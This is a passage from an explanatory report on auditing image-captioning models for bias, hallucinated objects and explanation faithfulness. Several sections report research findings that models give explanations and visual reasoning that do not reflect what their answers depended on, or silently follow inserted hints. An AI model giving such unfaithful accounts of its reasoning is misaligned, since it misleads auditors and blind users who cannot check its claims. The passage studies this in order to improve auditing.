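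| Captions by | From the meaning of the whole sentence | From 100 common words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Att2in | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| AoANet | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Oscar | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The captioners show less difference than people do on the first test and slightly more on the second. The second comparison is uncertain because the figure for human captions has a margin of about 0.04. Some of the difference is also harmless. For example, AoANet's captions used "road" more for the darker group and "street" more for the lighter one, although the scenes were alike. Zhao and colleagues warn that failing to find a bias with one of these tests doesn't mean there is none.

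### Changing one attribute

Real photographs never match exactly, so other researchers edit or generate the second image. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes two earlier collections, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, in which race and gender vary while the other content stays similar. Its own method edits only the face in a real photograph, so the clothes, room and lighting stay the same. The paper tests models on choices and salary recommendations, but an auditor could request captions for the same pairs.

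An auditor can test what influenced a single caption by editing part of the photograph and comparing the captions before and after. If "doctor" becomes "nurse" when only the face changes, the face affected the caption for that photograph. Without access to probabilities, the auditor can't hold the earlier words fixed, so the comparison captures the edit's total effect, including any effect through those words. This test is narrower than sending a blank or unrelated image because the rest of the scene stays the same.

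An edit can change more than the auditor intended. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) altered features unrelated to gender, for instance by shifting the colours or covering a random object. Even small changes altered the models' predictions and the amount of gender bias that the benchmarks measured. A generated image of a woman may also have softer light, a different camera angle or a tidier desk than the matching image of a man, and any of these could have changed the caption. Editing only the face avoids many such differences, but it can leave a face that doesn't fit the hair or body, which is unfamiliar input for the model.

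A control edit can help show whether gender caused a change in the caption. Suppose an auditor turns the man in each of 100 photographs into a woman, and "doctor" becomes "nurse" in 12 captions. If replacing the man's face with another man's causes the same change in 9 of those 12, gender accounts for only about 3. Captioning each original image twice also helps, because a service that picks words at random may change "doctor" to "nurse" without any edit.

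### Asking the model for its reasons

An auditor can also ask a vision-language model why it wrote a word, and the model will answer. Suppose it wrote "fork" for a plate without one. Because that word is already in the conversation, the model may reply that there is a fork beside the plate. The reply would read the same if the model had detected a fork. According to Casper and colleagues, language models' justifications for their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

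Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, compared what models rely on when they answer and when they explain. They computed Shapley values φ for every text token and image patch, and defined

text share = Σ|φ of text tokens| / (Σ|φ of text tokens| + Σ|φ of image patches|)

If the text values are 0.30 and −0.10 and the image values are 0.08 and −0.02, the text share is 0.40/0.50 = 80%. The text share was between 85% and 97% when the four tested models, each with 7 billion parameters, answered questions about photographs.

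The text includes the question, which any model needs in order to answer, so these figures don't mean that the models guessed 85% of their answers from language priors. Comparing answers with explanations is more informative. The text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations, so the models used the image more when justifying an answer than when choosing it.

A second measure, CC-SHAP, compares how individual tokens contribute to the answer and to the explanation. It is 1 if the contributions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In multiple-choice tests with correct and altered captions, three of the four models had negative scores, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones. On open questions, all but one scored above zero. A low score is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because describing the evidence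 for an answer may take more visual detail than giving the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank say they measure self-consistency, and leave open how well an explanation matches the model's inner workings.

Shapley values require probabilities, so an auditor with only captions can't repeat this test. Simpler tests change the input and compare the replies. One adds a remark such as "I think the answer is A". If the model switches to A without mentioning the remark, its explanation fails the test. On open questions, these tests gave scores of either 0% or 100%, depending on the test and the model, because nobody had a good rule for when two answers count as the same. In one case, BakLLaVA first said a horse was on the sidewalk. After the researchers inserted "trial and error", it placed the horse at a city intersection, which was more accurate. Captions vary even more in wording, so the same problem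 would be worse for them.

### Stated visual reasoning

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not show what the answer depended on. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studies models that mix visual evidence with text in their reasoning. Corrupting the visual evidence barely changed the answers, while altering the text changed them significantly. The visual evidence was also often inaccurate even when the answer was right. The paper attributes this to training that rewarded models for including visual evidence whether or not it was correct. An auditor who sees the right region marked in the reasoning could therefore easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model used it.

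*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) separates reasoning steps that describe the image from those that draw conclusions. Other vision-language models then check whether each description fits the image. The tested models sometimes reached correct answers through false descriptions, and sometimes described the image correctly but answered wrongly. This check needs only the text and the image, so it would work on a closed model. But the paper calls a description "faithful" if it is true of the image, and a true description can still play no part in the answer, as the corruption test showed.

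*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to write an explanation that mentions only the objects that matter to its decision, and then to answer with that explanation still available. This is useful because an auditor can test the explanation by editing the image. If the explanation mentions the plate but not the tablecloth, removing the plate should change the answer more often than removing the tablecloth.

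### Readers who can't check the caption

Blind readers have less information than an auditor, because they can't compare the caption with the picture. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) summarises research in which blind users developed their own ways of checking AI descriptions but still found errors hard to detect. Some also treated AI as more authoritative than it is.

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), blind and low-vision people kept a diary of using an application built on GPT-4o. The descriptions of their photographs had a mean accuracy of 2.9 out of 3. In 375 of 551 diary entries, participants asked the model follow-up questions, and the study found hallucinations in the answers to 22% of these questions. Trust and satisfaction were high, and exceeded those for an older captioning model in a previous study by the same group. The accurate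 descriptions may have led participants to trust the later answers more than they should have. The accuracy score and the hallucination rate use different scales, but they suggest that an audit of first descriptions alone would miss much of the risk to these users.

Some users compare descriptions from several tools, use their other senses or ask a sighted person. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) tested a version of the first strategy by giving blind and low-vision participants varying descriptions of the same image. Participants were 4.9 times as able to identify unreliable claims as when they received a single description, and they rated the descriptions as less reliable. If one description mentions a fork and two don't, the fork is doubtful. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar captions may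 all tend to mention a fork beside a plate, whether or not one is there.

### What each kind of access allows

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a model. Queries work on any model design and show how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but consider them insufficient, partly because nobody can try every input and partly because outputs reveal little about how to fix a fault.

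An auditor can learn a good deal more if token probabilities are available too. In *MetaToken*, Fieback, Spiegelberg and Gottschalk (2024) trained a small classifier to flag invented objects from the token probabilities, the object's position in the caption, how often the caption mentions it and the attention on the image. The classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.92. Only the attention features need an open model. For two of the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the probability of the written word was close to useless by itself, so combining features probably matters.

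Auditors can study a model's weights without the weights leaving the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that prevents copying, or work on the developer's premises. Access to training data is a separate kind, because someone who has only the data can't query the model. The table applies Casper and colleagues' distinctions to captioning. Each of the first three rows also includes the methods in any rows above it.

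| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | count invented objects, compare groups, measure leakage, edit images, ask for reasons | the image's direct effect on a word |
| Probabilities of any caption the auditor supplies | hold the caption fixed, hide regions (RISE, EAGLE), compute Shapley values | what the network represents inside |
| Weights | draw attention maps, trace relevance, read and edit features | where the network learned a habit |
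| Training data, together with one of the above | look for annotation habits, measure amplification and, with the training code, retrain without suspect captions | the route to a particular word, unless the auditor also has the weights |
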